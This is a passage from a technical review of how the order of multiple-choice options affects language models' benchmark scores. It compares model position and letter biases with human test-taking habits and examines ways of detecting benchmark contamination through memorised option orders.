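and the placement range can never exceed the flip rate. Across Ok and colleagues' benchmarks with at least four options, it averaged 16.7 points. In the Iranian entrance test, Hohensinn and Baghaei's estimates imply a difference of at most 1.7 points. On the logit scale the contrast is similar, at about 0.67 against 0.067 for a test taker who gets half the questions right.

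The tenfold difference seems to be strong evidence against the likeness between models and people, although the two figures measure different things. Chance inflates the models' figure somewhat, because the best and worst of several accuracies would differ even if a model had no preference. If a model flips on 40% of 535 questions and is right half the time on those, we would expect chance alone to produce a range of about 3 points. The 41 models also include many small and old ones. Neither fact comes close to explaining the tenfold difference.

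Averaging matters much more. Each Iranian estimate combines thousands of people, whose habits partly cancel out. Suppose one candidate scores 70% when the correct answer is always first and 60% when it is always last, while another does the opposite. Each has a range of 10 points, but their average is 65% in both cases. A model is a single test taker, so its placement range is not reduced by this kind of averaging.

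Order effects in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average, as they did for four of the five models Labruna and colleagues tested on reading questions without passages. These models' scores differed between the two orders by 9.5 points on average, but two did better with the correct answer first and two with it second, so the group scored 69.8% in one order and 69.9% in the other. These figures exclude Llama, which gave an invalid reply to more than a quarter of the questions in one order. Including it raises the average difference to 15 points and the group difference to 7, so the cancellation depends on which models are in the group.

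Changes in a single model's answers can also cancel out. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated three options, including "unknown", on a test of social bias. The model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer on 7.8% of the questions. Yet its rate of choosing "unknown" under a single fixed rotation was only 0.21 points from the average over all three rotations.

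People also spread their guesses across positions over a whole exam, which weakens their position preferences. A model that gets each question in a fresh prompt has no earlier answers to balance, so it is better compared with people answering isolated questions, where Attali and Bar-Hillel found a preference of up to 3 or 4 to 1 for middle positions. At 3 to 1, each middle position of a four-option question gets 37.5% of guesses and each end gets 12.5%. Someone who knows half the answers would then score 68.75% if every correct answer were in the same middle position and 56.25% if every one were at the same end, a range of 12.5 points. At 4 to 1, the range would be 15 points. These are upper figures and assume that the preference applies equally to every guess, but they are close to the models' range of 16.7 points.

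The fairest comparison would be with one person who answers the same questions several times, with the options in different orders and enough time in between to forget the answers. Some questions would have to be repeated in their original order, to measure how often people change their minds anyway, as the repeated run does for closed models. The human experiments did not include such a test, so the range for a typical person is unknown. The size of the models' effect is therefore weaker evidence against a human-like cause than it appears from the raw figures.

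### The direction of the effect

In the large experiments, people did slightly better when the correct answer came early, while Attali and Bar-Hillel found that people did better when it was in the middle. Some models also favour early positions. Tamba found that weaker models' accuracy fell steadily as the correct answer moved from A to D, and that for models in a narrow range of ability it fell only at D. Claude's small preference for the first response in the nuclear scenarios is consistent with this pattern, as is GPT-4's behaviour with its two leading options.

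Other models favour different positions, and the same model often changes direction with the task. Gemma-3-12B favoured the first of two rated answers but strongly favoured the second of two Reddit comments. All five models that Labruna and colleagues tested preferred the second comment, whereas four of the five preferred the first rated answer. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows and rebuts a weaker one. The prompts left out the original post, so the two comments could easily have looked like an argument and a reply.

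People also favour different positions in different settings, such as the middle on exams and the ends on menus. But the human patterns recur in large groups, while models given the same questions often differ in which side they favour. On the unanswerable reading questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the designated answer 70.5% of the time when it came first and 28.8% when it came second, while Gemma had the opposite preference. Ok and colleagues likewise found that few models' preferences rose or fell steadily from the first letter to the last. Answers that changed when the options were rotated tended to fall on letters that the same model favoured on other questions, though rotation cannot separate the effect of a letter from that of its position.

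## Whether models favour a letter or a place in the list

Under lettered scoring, a language model answers with a token such as "A" or "D", which has also appeared in many other contexts in its training text. The model may give "A" extra probability whatever option it labels. Reordering the options then changes the answer because a different option now carries the favoured letter. This is the strongest argument that option order affects language models in a way that has no human counterpart, since the effect does not depend on human habits of reading and guessing.

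In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks and argued that models mainly favour certain option letters, which they call token bias, rather than certain places in the list, which is position bias. If that is right, research on how people respond to position explains little about models.

### Why reordering cannot separate letters from places

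Moving an option changes both its letter and its place in the list, so a model that favours the letter A gives the same answers in every order as one that favours the first place. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection to Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who attributed their results partly to position.

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list by changing the letters and places independently. The table applies this idea to the question about the Earth's core, with one row for each place in the list.

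| Published question | Only the letters reversed | Whole lines reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | D. basalt | D. quartz |
| B. iron | C. iron | C. magma |
| C. magma | B. magma | B. iron |
| D. quartz | A. quartz | A. basalt |

Suppose a question lists basalt first, as option A, and quartz last. If only the letters are reversed, quartz becomes option A while basalt stays first, so a model that always answers A switches to quartz and a model that always picks the first option stays with basalt. If whole lines are reversed, each letter moves with its answer, so the model that always answers A stays with basalt and the model that always picks the first option switches to quartz.

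Evaluators can also replace the letters with other symbols or remove them, but the results are harder to interpret. Models may favour some of the new symbols over others. Alzahrani and colleagues found this even with rare symbols that have no natural order, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. Without labels, a model cannot answer with a letter, so the evaluator must read its answer in a different way.

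### What happened when the labels moved or disappeared

Zheng and colleagues began by moving every key in MMLU to the same letter, without giving the models any solved examples.

| Model | Published order | All keys at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
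| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

When the correct answer was always option A, Llama-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been 14 points ahead with the options in their published order. A preference for either the letter or its place in the list could explain this result.

In their next experiment, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was labelled A, B, C or D, and measured unevenness as the standard deviation of those four accuracies. With ordinary labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo's unevenness on MMLU was 5.5 points. If the cause were a preference for a place in the list, shuffling should have almost eliminated the unevenness, because each letter could then appear in any place. It fell only to 5.1 points. This is the best evidence for a letter prior, although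 shuffling the labels also lowered the model's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. The model may have been unsure more often, which would strengthen any preference for a letter.

Zheng and colleagues then removed the labels:

| Model | Unevenness with letters | Unevenness without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 17.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 |
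| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Average of all 20 models | 12.4 | 6.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's remaining 1.0 points are close to what chance would produce with about 3,500 questions per letter, so its preference seems to have depended almost entirely on the letters. For Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, most of the unevenness remained, and for Llama-2-13B it grew, perhaps because its letter and place preferences had partly cancelled each other out. Zheng and colleagues conclude that letter priors are the main cause, and that position bias exists but varies irregularly between models and tasks. On average, though, removing the letters left about half of the unevenness.

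Even this rough division is uncertain, because removing the letters also changed how the models answered. With letters, the open models had to give one letter. Without letters, the evaluator compared the probabilities these models gave to the full text of each option, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new way of answering.

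Nowak and colleagues varied the labels and the form of the answer separately in their experiment with nonsense questions. When models had to give the full text of an option, six of the 13 came close to chance, even with the letters still in the list. Removing the letters as well raised the number to eight. This experiment measured how far models copied a pattern from solved examples, rather than a standing preference for a letter.

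*Look at the Text* (2024) also compares first-token probabilities with written answers, and its subtitle calls instruction-tuned models "more robust multiple choice selectors than you think". Measuring a model's preference for certain letters from first-token probabilities may therefore overstate how much its written answers depend on letters.

### How PriDe estimates a letter prior

Zheng and colleagues' correction method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), treats the probability of each letter as the product of two parts:

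P(letter) ∝ prior of the letter × belief in the option it labels

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. PriDe assumes that the prior of a letter and the model's belief in an option both stay the same when the options move. It gives the model a question in its cyclic orders, in which every option carries every letter once. Averaging the logarithm of a letter's probability over these orders gives each letter the same total contribution from the beliefs, so only the priors can make the averages differ:

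prior of the letter ∝ exp(average of log P(letter) over the cyclic orders)

For example, suppose a model's beliefs about the Earth's core are iron 50%, magma 30%, basalt 15% and quartz 5%, and that its prior for A is twice that for each other letter. The two parts multiply to give these probabilities:

| Order of the options | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt, iron, magma, quartz | 26% | 43% | 26% | 4% | iron |
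| quartz, basalt, iron, magma | 10% | 14% | 48% | 29% | iron |
| magma, quartz, basalt, iron | 46% | 4% | 12% | 38% | magma |
| iron, magma, quartz, basalt | 67% | 20% | 3% | 10% | iron |

The model changes its answer only when magma, its second choice, is option A. PriDe uses only the probabilities in the table, not the correct answer. Averaging the logarithms in each column and converting back gives about 29.6% for A and 14.8% for each of the others. These rescale to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, which recovers the two-to-one prior. In the third order, dividing by the prior changes magma from 46% to 1.15 and iron from 38% to 1.9, so the answer becomes iron. After rescaling, the four probabilities match the original beliefs.

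The radiator question from the previous section shows how strong a real prior might have to be. When "heat" stood at B or C, Phi-3-mini gave that letter a probability of 44% and A 56%. When "heat" stood at D, it gave D 32% and A 68%. Dividing by a prior would make the model answer "heat" every time only if A's prior were more than 1.27 times those of B and C, and more than 2.1 times that of D.

To save computation, PriDe estimates the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides the average out of the model's answer probabilities on the rest. This works only if a model favours the same letters on different questions. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects. Llama-30B leaned towards A and B on several benchmarks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo towards C and B. But models from the same family, trained on the same data, leaned towards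 different letters, so the frequency of each letter in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. Adding five solved examples could also change the preference, as it did for Llama-30B, which avoided C without examples but favoured it with them.

PriDe can't distinguish a preference for letters from a preference for places, because a cyclic order leaves the letter A at the top of the list. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated prior contains both. In the worked example, a preference for the first place in the list would produce the same table, and PriDe would remove it in the same way.

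A letter prior also fits the uncertainty explanation. In the worked example, doubling the probability of A can change the answer only if the option at A would otherwise have more than half the probability of the best alternative. When PriDe changed an answer, the model had usually given its original choice a low probability, and the new answer was typically one of its two most probable options. The prior therefore has the most influence when the model is uncertain, as a student would be when guessing.

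### Where the changed answers fall

Ok and colleagues tested whether this prior predicts where changed answers fall. For each model and benchmark, they estimated the prior on 5% of the questions and compared it with the answers to flipping questions among the remaining 95%. They measured similarity with a cosine, which is 1 when both patterns favour the same letters in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The median cosine on four-option benchmarks was 0.87, compared with −0.10 when they scrambled the prior's letters.

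Dividing out the prior reduced the lean of the flipped answers by about 36% on average, while dividing out a scrambled prior increased it by about 34%. But the flip rate fell by only 2%. If PriDe's assumptions held exactly and the prior for each question were known, its correction would make a model choose the same option in every order. In practice, the answers to some questions stopped flipping and the answers to others started.

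The estimated prior therefore helps explain which letters the changed answers fall on, but explains little of why they change. This may be because PriDe applies an average prior to questions whose individual priors differ, or because the positions of the other options affect how strongly a model favours an option's content, as the twenty-option experiment in *Consider, Then Choose* suggests.

This comparison also uses cyclic orders, so it shows that models have consistent preferences regardless of the options' content, but it does not show whether those preferences are for letters or for places in the list.

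### A legal exam with the questions hidden

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, came to the opposite conclusion from Zheng and colleagues. The study used four-option items from an official Ukrainian exam for appellate judge candidates. Ovcharov hid the questions to see whether models could find the correct answer from the options alone. Three models answered 400 items this way, with the correct answer in each of the four places in turn.

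If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy when the correct answer is in a given place equals the share of its answers that go to that place. The four shares add up to 100%, so the four accuracies do too, however strong the preference. A higher total means that the model got some information from the options.

| Model | Best minus worst accuracy | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy |
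|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 108.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 142.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 200.9% | 50.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first only 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any place in the list, although it answered without seeing the questions.

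Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. If the preference belonged to the Latin letters, it should have changed.

| Share of answers | Latin letters | Cyrillic letters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, first place | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, last place | 41.5% | 47.7% | 31.0% |
| Nova Pro, first place | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.2% |

Sonnet avoided the first place equally strongly with all three sets of labels, but its preference for the last place was much weaker with digits. Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second".

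This conclusion is based on two models, and the labels always stayed in their usual order. The letter A, its Cyrillic counterpart and the digit 1 are different tokens, but each is the first label in its series, so a model that avoids first labels would behave just like one that avoids the first place in the list. Shuffling the labels, as Zheng and colleagues did, would distinguish these two tendencies.

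Hiding the questions also exaggerates how much the preferences would matter in an ordinary test. With the questions visible, Sonnet answered 74% of these items correctly in their published order, so it would have needed to guess far less often.

The experiment is still useful as a measure of guessing habits. Sonnet favoured the last place over the first by almost six to one, a stronger preference than people show for middle places on isolated questions. In a related test that also left out the questions, using about 8,000 of the exam's items, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time. Ovcharov did not test people, but neither model's preference resembles the habits researchers have found in large groups of people.

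### Models that never produce a letter

If the order effect came only from producing a letter, it should disappear in a model that doesn't produce one. *Maya a1* reports results for such a model, Laya, a small model that puts a marker beside each option and computes a score at each marker. Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when the order of the options changed. It was right 77.1% of the time when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last.

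The study also assigned letters to places at random and gave Laya options with identical descriptions, so any preference had to be for a place or a letter. With twelve options, the most favoured place received 18% of the probability and the least favoured 4%. Making the distribution even across places would have required moving 21.6% of the probability, and making it even across letters would have required moving 12.5%. With three options, the two figures were about equal, at 6.0% and 6.4%.

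The researchers then trained a version with a layout in which all options start at the same position number and none can draw information from another. Its flip rate was 0.5%, compared with 7.2% for a version trained on the same data with the ordinary layout. With twelve identical options, the imbalance between places fell to 2.0%, but the imbalance between letters was still 6.2%. The effect of place in this model therefore depends on how it processes the list. Its preference for certain letters is a separate effect that can occur without the model producing any letters.

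### How a model's architecture creates an effect of place

Most language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from others. In most models that generate text, attention is causal, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Transformers also encode the position of each token. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) identifies causal attention and position encoding as the parts of the architecture that make the order of passages matter. The other parts process a passage the same way wherever it appears.

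Causal attention can give early tokens extra influence, which builds up over the layers. Suppose a text has three tokens, and in each layer every token draws equally on itself and those before it. After one layer, half of the second token's information comes from the first, and the third token's information comes equally from all three. In the second layer, the third token draws on these mixtures, so its information then comes 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself.

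*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this tendency grows with the number of layers, and that position encodings that weaken attention between distant tokens partly offset it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of residual connections, which carry each token's information forward to the next layer. In this analysis, the combination often favours the beginning and end of a text over the middle.

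The architecture explains why place can matter, but not which place a given model will prefer. It doesn't imply that models favour the first and last options, because the text usually begins with an instruction or a question, and the options take up only a small part of it. Models with similar architectures also favour different options, so training must largely determine which ones a model favours.

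Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, show the importance of causal attention by moving the passage in reading questions. They tested 21 models with the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. When the passage came last, the models had to process the options without any information from it. Models that can draw on text in both directions showed almost no difference. Blocking the options' access to the passage lowered accuracy to 42.5% even when the passage came first. When the passage came last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

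The loss was also larger when the correct answer was at A (22.4 points) than when it was at D (9.9 points). Ok and Lee suggest that later options benefit from being closer to the passage, but the same pattern could arise if models tend to choose D when unsure.

In an ordinary list, causal attention creates a similar asymmetry, because the model processes D with access to A, B and C but processes A without access to the other options. Causal attention can't be the only source of place effects, though, because Laya processes text in both directions and still changes its answers.

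These mechanisms differ from one proposed for people, who may settle on an early option without reading the rest. A language model processes the whole list before it answers, so stopping early cannot explain why it favours the first option. It could still resemble a person in another way, because early distractors can affect how it processes the key.

### Which preference matters in which test

For the open models of 2023 under lettered scoring, letter priors were probably the larger influence on average, but some models strongly preferred certain places in the list. The evidence on models from 2026 is more limited. The legal study suggests that place mattered more than letter for two models that wrote a letter as their answer, and GPT-5.6 hardly favoured any place. This evidence does not support applying Zheng and colleagues' conclusion to all models, or treating every difference between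 letters as a letter prior.

How a test reads a model's answer matters as much as which model it tests. If the test compares the probabilities of the option letters, any prior preference for a letter directly affects the result. Asking for the full text of an option removes this effect, but an option's place in the list can still influence the choice. Cloze scoring avoids both effects because it scores each option separately, without showing the model the list.

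A letter prior also has a partial human counterpart. A student who has learned to choose C when unsure is much like a model whose prior decides between two close options. An ordinary exam cannot show whether the student favours the letter C or the third place, because C is always third. Restaurant diners in Eran Dayan's study favoured items at the ends of a menu, which suggests that people can prefer places even without letters, but it is unclear whether they also prefer some letters as such.

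The exam results limit how much a preference for certain letters could affect group results. In the Iranian entrance test, moving the correct answer changed both its letter and its place, so the estimated maximum loss of 1.7 points includes both effects. The average preference for certain letters could be larger only if a preference for places happened to offset it. Individual candidates could still have strong preferences for different letters that cancel out in the average.

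## Whether the published option order is special

Memorization would make a benchmark's published option order special, whereas uncertainty, letter priors and place preferences would not. If a model's training data included the question about the Earth's core followed by "Answer: B", the model may have learned to answer B without learning that the core is mostly iron. It would then get the reordered version wrong, because B labels quartz there.

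Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in training data, is common enough to make this plausible. Alzahrani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 restored the missing part of MMLU questions on 29% of attempts. They also suspected that Yi-6B, which fell from third to ninth after their shuffle, had overfitted to MMLU's style, but they couldn't check because its training data is not public.

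### What memorised letters predict

A model that remembers letters should be more accurate in the published order than in an average order:

published-order advantage = accuracy in the published order − average accuracy over random orders

Methods that look for contamination by changing the option order rely on this prediction, according to the survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024). The other explanations don't require the published order to have any advantage, because gains and losses from moving the options can cancel out.

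The published order's advantage depends on how many questions the model can answer only by remembering the correct letter. It gets each of these right in the published order but in only about a quarter of random orders, so memorised letters on 4% of the questions would produce an advantage of about 3 points. Joint accuracy can't be used to detect this memorisation, because it also falls when the model is just guessing.

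An evaluator can also use wrong answers to test whether a model has memorized the published letter. In the reordered question about the Earth's core, a model that has memorized "B" picks quartz, while a model that rates both iron and magma as likely picks magma if it errs. The evaluator can count how often wrong answers after a shuffle use the letter that was correct in the published version, and compare this with how often the model chooses that letter in general.

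The direct comparisons by Guan and colleagues and by Ku mostly show little or no advantage for the published order. But the two small models Ku tested answered so many of the 1,037 questions inconsistently that Ku could have missed an advantage of 2 or 3 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues' results allow a larger test. They ran eleven models on all of MMLU without examples, first in the published order and then with every correct answer placed at A, B, C and D in turn. The average of the last four runs approximates the average over all option orders. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores.

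| Model | Published order | Average of four key positions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.81% | 39.10% | +2.71 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 61.11% | 59.20% | +1.91 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.37% | 44.63% | +1.74 |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.44% | 65.06% | +0.38 |
| Yi-34B | 73.38% | 73.33% | +0.05 |
| Yi-6B | 61.12% | 62.17% | −1.05 |

The other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points from the published order, and the average gain over all eleven is 0.8. If the published order were not special, chance would seldom move a model by more than about 0.7 points, and four of the six Llama 2 models exceed that. The true advantage may be about a third larger, because the average used for comparison probably includes the published order as one of the four key positions. Even that is tiny compared with the 43 points by which Llama-2-7B's accuracy varied with the position of the key. Yi-6B,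 the model under suspicion, did slightly worse in the published order.

### Other reasons for an advantage

An uneven answer key can make a model appear to have memorised the published option order. If a benchmark's key is at A more often than at other letters, a model that favours A scores higher on the published order and loses that advantage when a shuffle evens out the key. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on Ovcharov's legal exam with the questions hidden, and its preference for A could explain most of the margin over 25% without any knowledge of the answers. It chose A 92% of the time, and the key was at A on 29.0% of the items. Multiplying the model's share of answers at each letter by the key's share there, and adding the four products, gives an expected score of 28.7%. An even key would lower that to 25%, so the score would fall by nearly 4 points even if the model had memorised nothing.

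With the questions visible, an evaluator can make the same correction by measuring accuracy with every key in each position and weighting the results by the published key:

expected accuracy = Σ (share of published keys at position j) × (accuracy with every key at position j)

Only an advantage larger than this figure suggests that the published order is special. Llama-2-7B did best when the correct answer was at A. An uneven answer key could explain the whole advantage only if about a third of MMLU's correct answers were at A, but they are spread much more evenly than that.

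The published order may also be easier in itself. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU's questions present their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, 0. They cite a 1993 paper by Huntley and Welch and a 2002 review by Haladyna and colleagues for the advice that test writers should keep such an order, because a random one may unnecessarily burden weaker test takers. They suggest that models may benefit in the same way. The 95% figure is hard to interpret because many MMLU options are phrases with no obvious order and the article's main text doesn't define "logical". For example, the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz are in alphabetical order, but that order does little to help anyone find the answer.

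Reversing a list of numerical options would separate the effect of logical order from that of memory. The options 3, 2, 1, 0 are as orderly as 0, 1, 2, 3, so a model that benefits from order should score just as well, while a model that has memorized the letter of the correct answer should fail. New questions would also help, because logical order should be an advantage even on questions that no model has encountered.

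A more mundane cause is that some options refer to other options, as in about 7% of the questions in Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample. Alzahrani and colleagues left such options unedited in their run on all of MMLU, so reordering the options could make a correct answer false. That alone could lower a model's score by a point or so.

Among Llama 2's base models, the advantage of the published order was 2.7 points for the version with 7 billion weights, 0.6 for 13 billion and 0.4 for 70 billion. This decline fits somewhat better with the published order helping weaker test takers than with models remembering answer letters, because larger models generally memorise more. However, larger models also have fewer questions on which a remembered letter could make a difference.

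### Answers without questions

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested for memorization by giving 17 open base models only the four options, without the question, and asking for the correct one. The questions came from six benchmarks: MMLU, its Chinese counterparts CMMLU and C-Eval, two sets of school science questions (ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

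Most models scored well above chance (25%). On MMLU, almost all of them kept more than half of their ordinary score. InternLM-2.5-7B reached 74.9% on HellaSwag, compared with 89.2% when it also had the text to continue. In subjects such as algebra and logic, where many questions have similar options, the models scored close to chance.

Cao and colleagues then shuffled the options, which barely changed average accuracy on ARC-Challenge (38.37% before, 38.19% after). Accuracy fell much more when they instead replaced the three distractors with distractors from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B dropped from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval. So the models usually needed the original options to find the answer, but not their original order.

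To see whether contamination could cause this, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects and kept another 15 subjects as a control. When the model was tested without the questions, its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the trained subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the control subjects. The rise on the control subjects suggests that the model also learned some general cues to correct options, but most of the gain on the trained subjects was specific to the questions it had trained on.

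Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason models can answer without the question. Their experiment shows that contamination can have this effect, but not that it explains the scores of the original 17 models. The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. In one of Ovcharov's items, the correct option is that a child may carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor has "various" in place of "minor", which is not legal language. Someone who knows the law can reject that distractor without seeing the question. Replacing the distractors would remove this kind of clue and also make any memory of the original set less useful.

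Ovcharov's results show that such clues, or something like them, can help models a great deal. GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of the 8,128 items correctly without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 49.3%, although the study had removed the items that another model could answer this way. To test whether the models had memorized the exam, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked them to reproduce it. Gemini did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But without the question, it was no more accurate on those items than on the others.

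Cao and colleagues' shuffle has another limit. A model that learned an answer letter together with a question may produce that letter only when the question is present, so removing the question could hide memorized letters that would affect results on an ordinary test.

### Why shuffling does not undo contamination

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, left the questions in place. They selected ten models that showed no signs of contamination, trained them on the benchmarks, and tested 20 ways of altering a benchmark, including reordering the options, that were meant to stop this training from helping. They measured success by comparing each model's answers to the altered questions before and after the training. The table shows how many answers changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, after three passes over the benchmark.

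| Benchmark | Options in published order | Options reordered |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.0% | 10.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 31.3% | 30.1% |

Reordering the options removed between 4% and 21% of the effect. It should have removed most of it if the models had learned only the answer letters. Some answers would have changed after any further training, whatever the models remembered, and reordering can't undo those changes. They were probably a small part of the effect, because only 3.5% of answers changed on newly generated questions about the same MMLU material, although those questions may have been easier.

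The likely reason is that the training text contains the options as well as the letter. A model that reads "B. iron" and then "Answer: B" can learn to connect the question with iron, and this connection still works when iron moves to D. An unchanged score after a shuffle is therefore no evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

Memory of test questions can also be much narrower. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights from scratch, adding test questions to the training data between 1 and 256 times. On some benchmarks, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on it. But models trained on multiple-choice versions of questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, did worse on the fill-in-the-blank versions as the number of copies increased. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions couldn't answer the originals. These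 results don't contradict Sun and colleagues', because a new format or wording is a bigger change than a new option order, but they make it unsafe to assume that memory survives every change.

Remembering a question doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) flagged MMLU questions for which a model could reproduce the text of an option. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 51% of its flagged questions correctly, and GPT-4o 87%. The training data may have contained some questions without their answers.

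The same distinction applies to leaked exams. A candidate who has only a list of letters, such as 1B, 2D, 3A, will fail if the examiners reorder the questions or the options. If the exam uses several booklets, the examiners may even catch this candidate, because the answers will match another booklet's key. Reordering doesn't affect a candidate who has studied the leaked questions and remembers "iron". In Ukraine, the commission that examines appellate judges publishes its whole bank of about 12,000 questions with the answers, so scrambling the options would hinder only people who had memorized the letters.

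A contaminated model is usually more like the candidate who has studied the questions. Reordering the questions wouldn't hinder it either, since it can identify each one by its wording.

### Detecting memorised orders

Memory of the published order can affect the probabilities that a model gives to the text, even when it does little for accuracy. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) computed the probability of a question with its four options in each of the 24 possible orders, and flagged the question as leaked if the published order was the most probable (*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*). If the order made no difference, this would happen for 1 question in 24, or 4.2%.

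They tested the method on 1,000 MMLU questions after training Llama-2-7B on half of them, and did the same with CMMLU and Qwen2-7B. The false alarms below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Passes over the questions | MMLU: leaked questions found | MMLU: false alarms | CMMLU: leaked questions found | CMMLU: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 26% | 6% |
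| 3 | 93% | 18% | 82% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 15% | 100% | 5% |

On CMMLU, the false alarm rate is close to the 4.2% expected by chance. On MMLU it is about four times as high. The logical order of MMLU's options could explain this, because a model that has learned how lists usually run will assign a higher probability to 0, 1, 2, 3 than to 2, 0, 3, 1. Some of these questions may also have been in Llama 2's original training data, in which case some of the false alarms are correct detections.

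A false-alarm rate of 20% makes the method unreliable for individual questions. If a model has seen a tenth of a benchmark once, only about a quarter of the flagged questions will have leaked. Ni and colleagues also have a version for benchmarks with options shuffled before training. It flags a question if any order of its options has an unusually high probability. After one training pass over MMLU, the strictest setting of this version found 29% of the leaked questions and wrongly flagged 27% of the others.

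For whole benchmarks, comparing models is more informative. On CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark with five options per question, Qwen2-72B gave the published order the highest probability for 42% of questions. Five options have 120 possible orders, so chance would give 0.8%. A logical order should raise the rate for every model, but Ni and colleagues report that the Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of other models. This is strong evidence that some models have memorised published option orders. *AnesSuite* (2025) applied the same test to 500 questions from its new anaesthesiology benchmark and found low rates for most models.

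Hidayat and colleagues compared the order test with methods that need less computation. They took questions that four models had got wrong, then used half of them for training. They report F1 scores, and a detector that flagged every question would score 67%. On MMLU, the order test scored between 79% and 85%. Comparing only two options at a time did about as well (83% to 87%), and so did checking whether the model could write out the options itself (82% to 88%). The last method doesn't need probabilities, so it also works on closed models, but it gives false alarms on questions with standard answer options such as "True, False".

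All these tests came immediately after training on the questions, when detection is easier. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, models given test questions only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end.

Cao and colleagues got much worse results from the order test. After they trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 HellaSwag questions, the test flagged only 4% of them, no more than chance. It also flagged 12% of 5,000 unused MMLU questions, another sign that MMLU's published order is unusually probable. Their own detector does not rely on the published order. It shuffles the options four times, hides the question, and flags the question if the model picks the correct option at least twice. It flagged 85% of the trained questions and 26% of the others, and random guessing would also produce a rate of 26%. But the trained questions all came from HellaSwag and the others all came from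 MMLU, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing the two benchmarks.

Question order can also reveal memorisation. A model that has memorised a benchmark file should assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tried this test on deliberately contaminated models and detected only a few of them.

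Position preferences can also distort tests for contamination. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) asks a model to pick the original text of a benchmark question from among altered versions. It puts the original in the position the model chooses least, so that a position preference isn't mistaken for memory.

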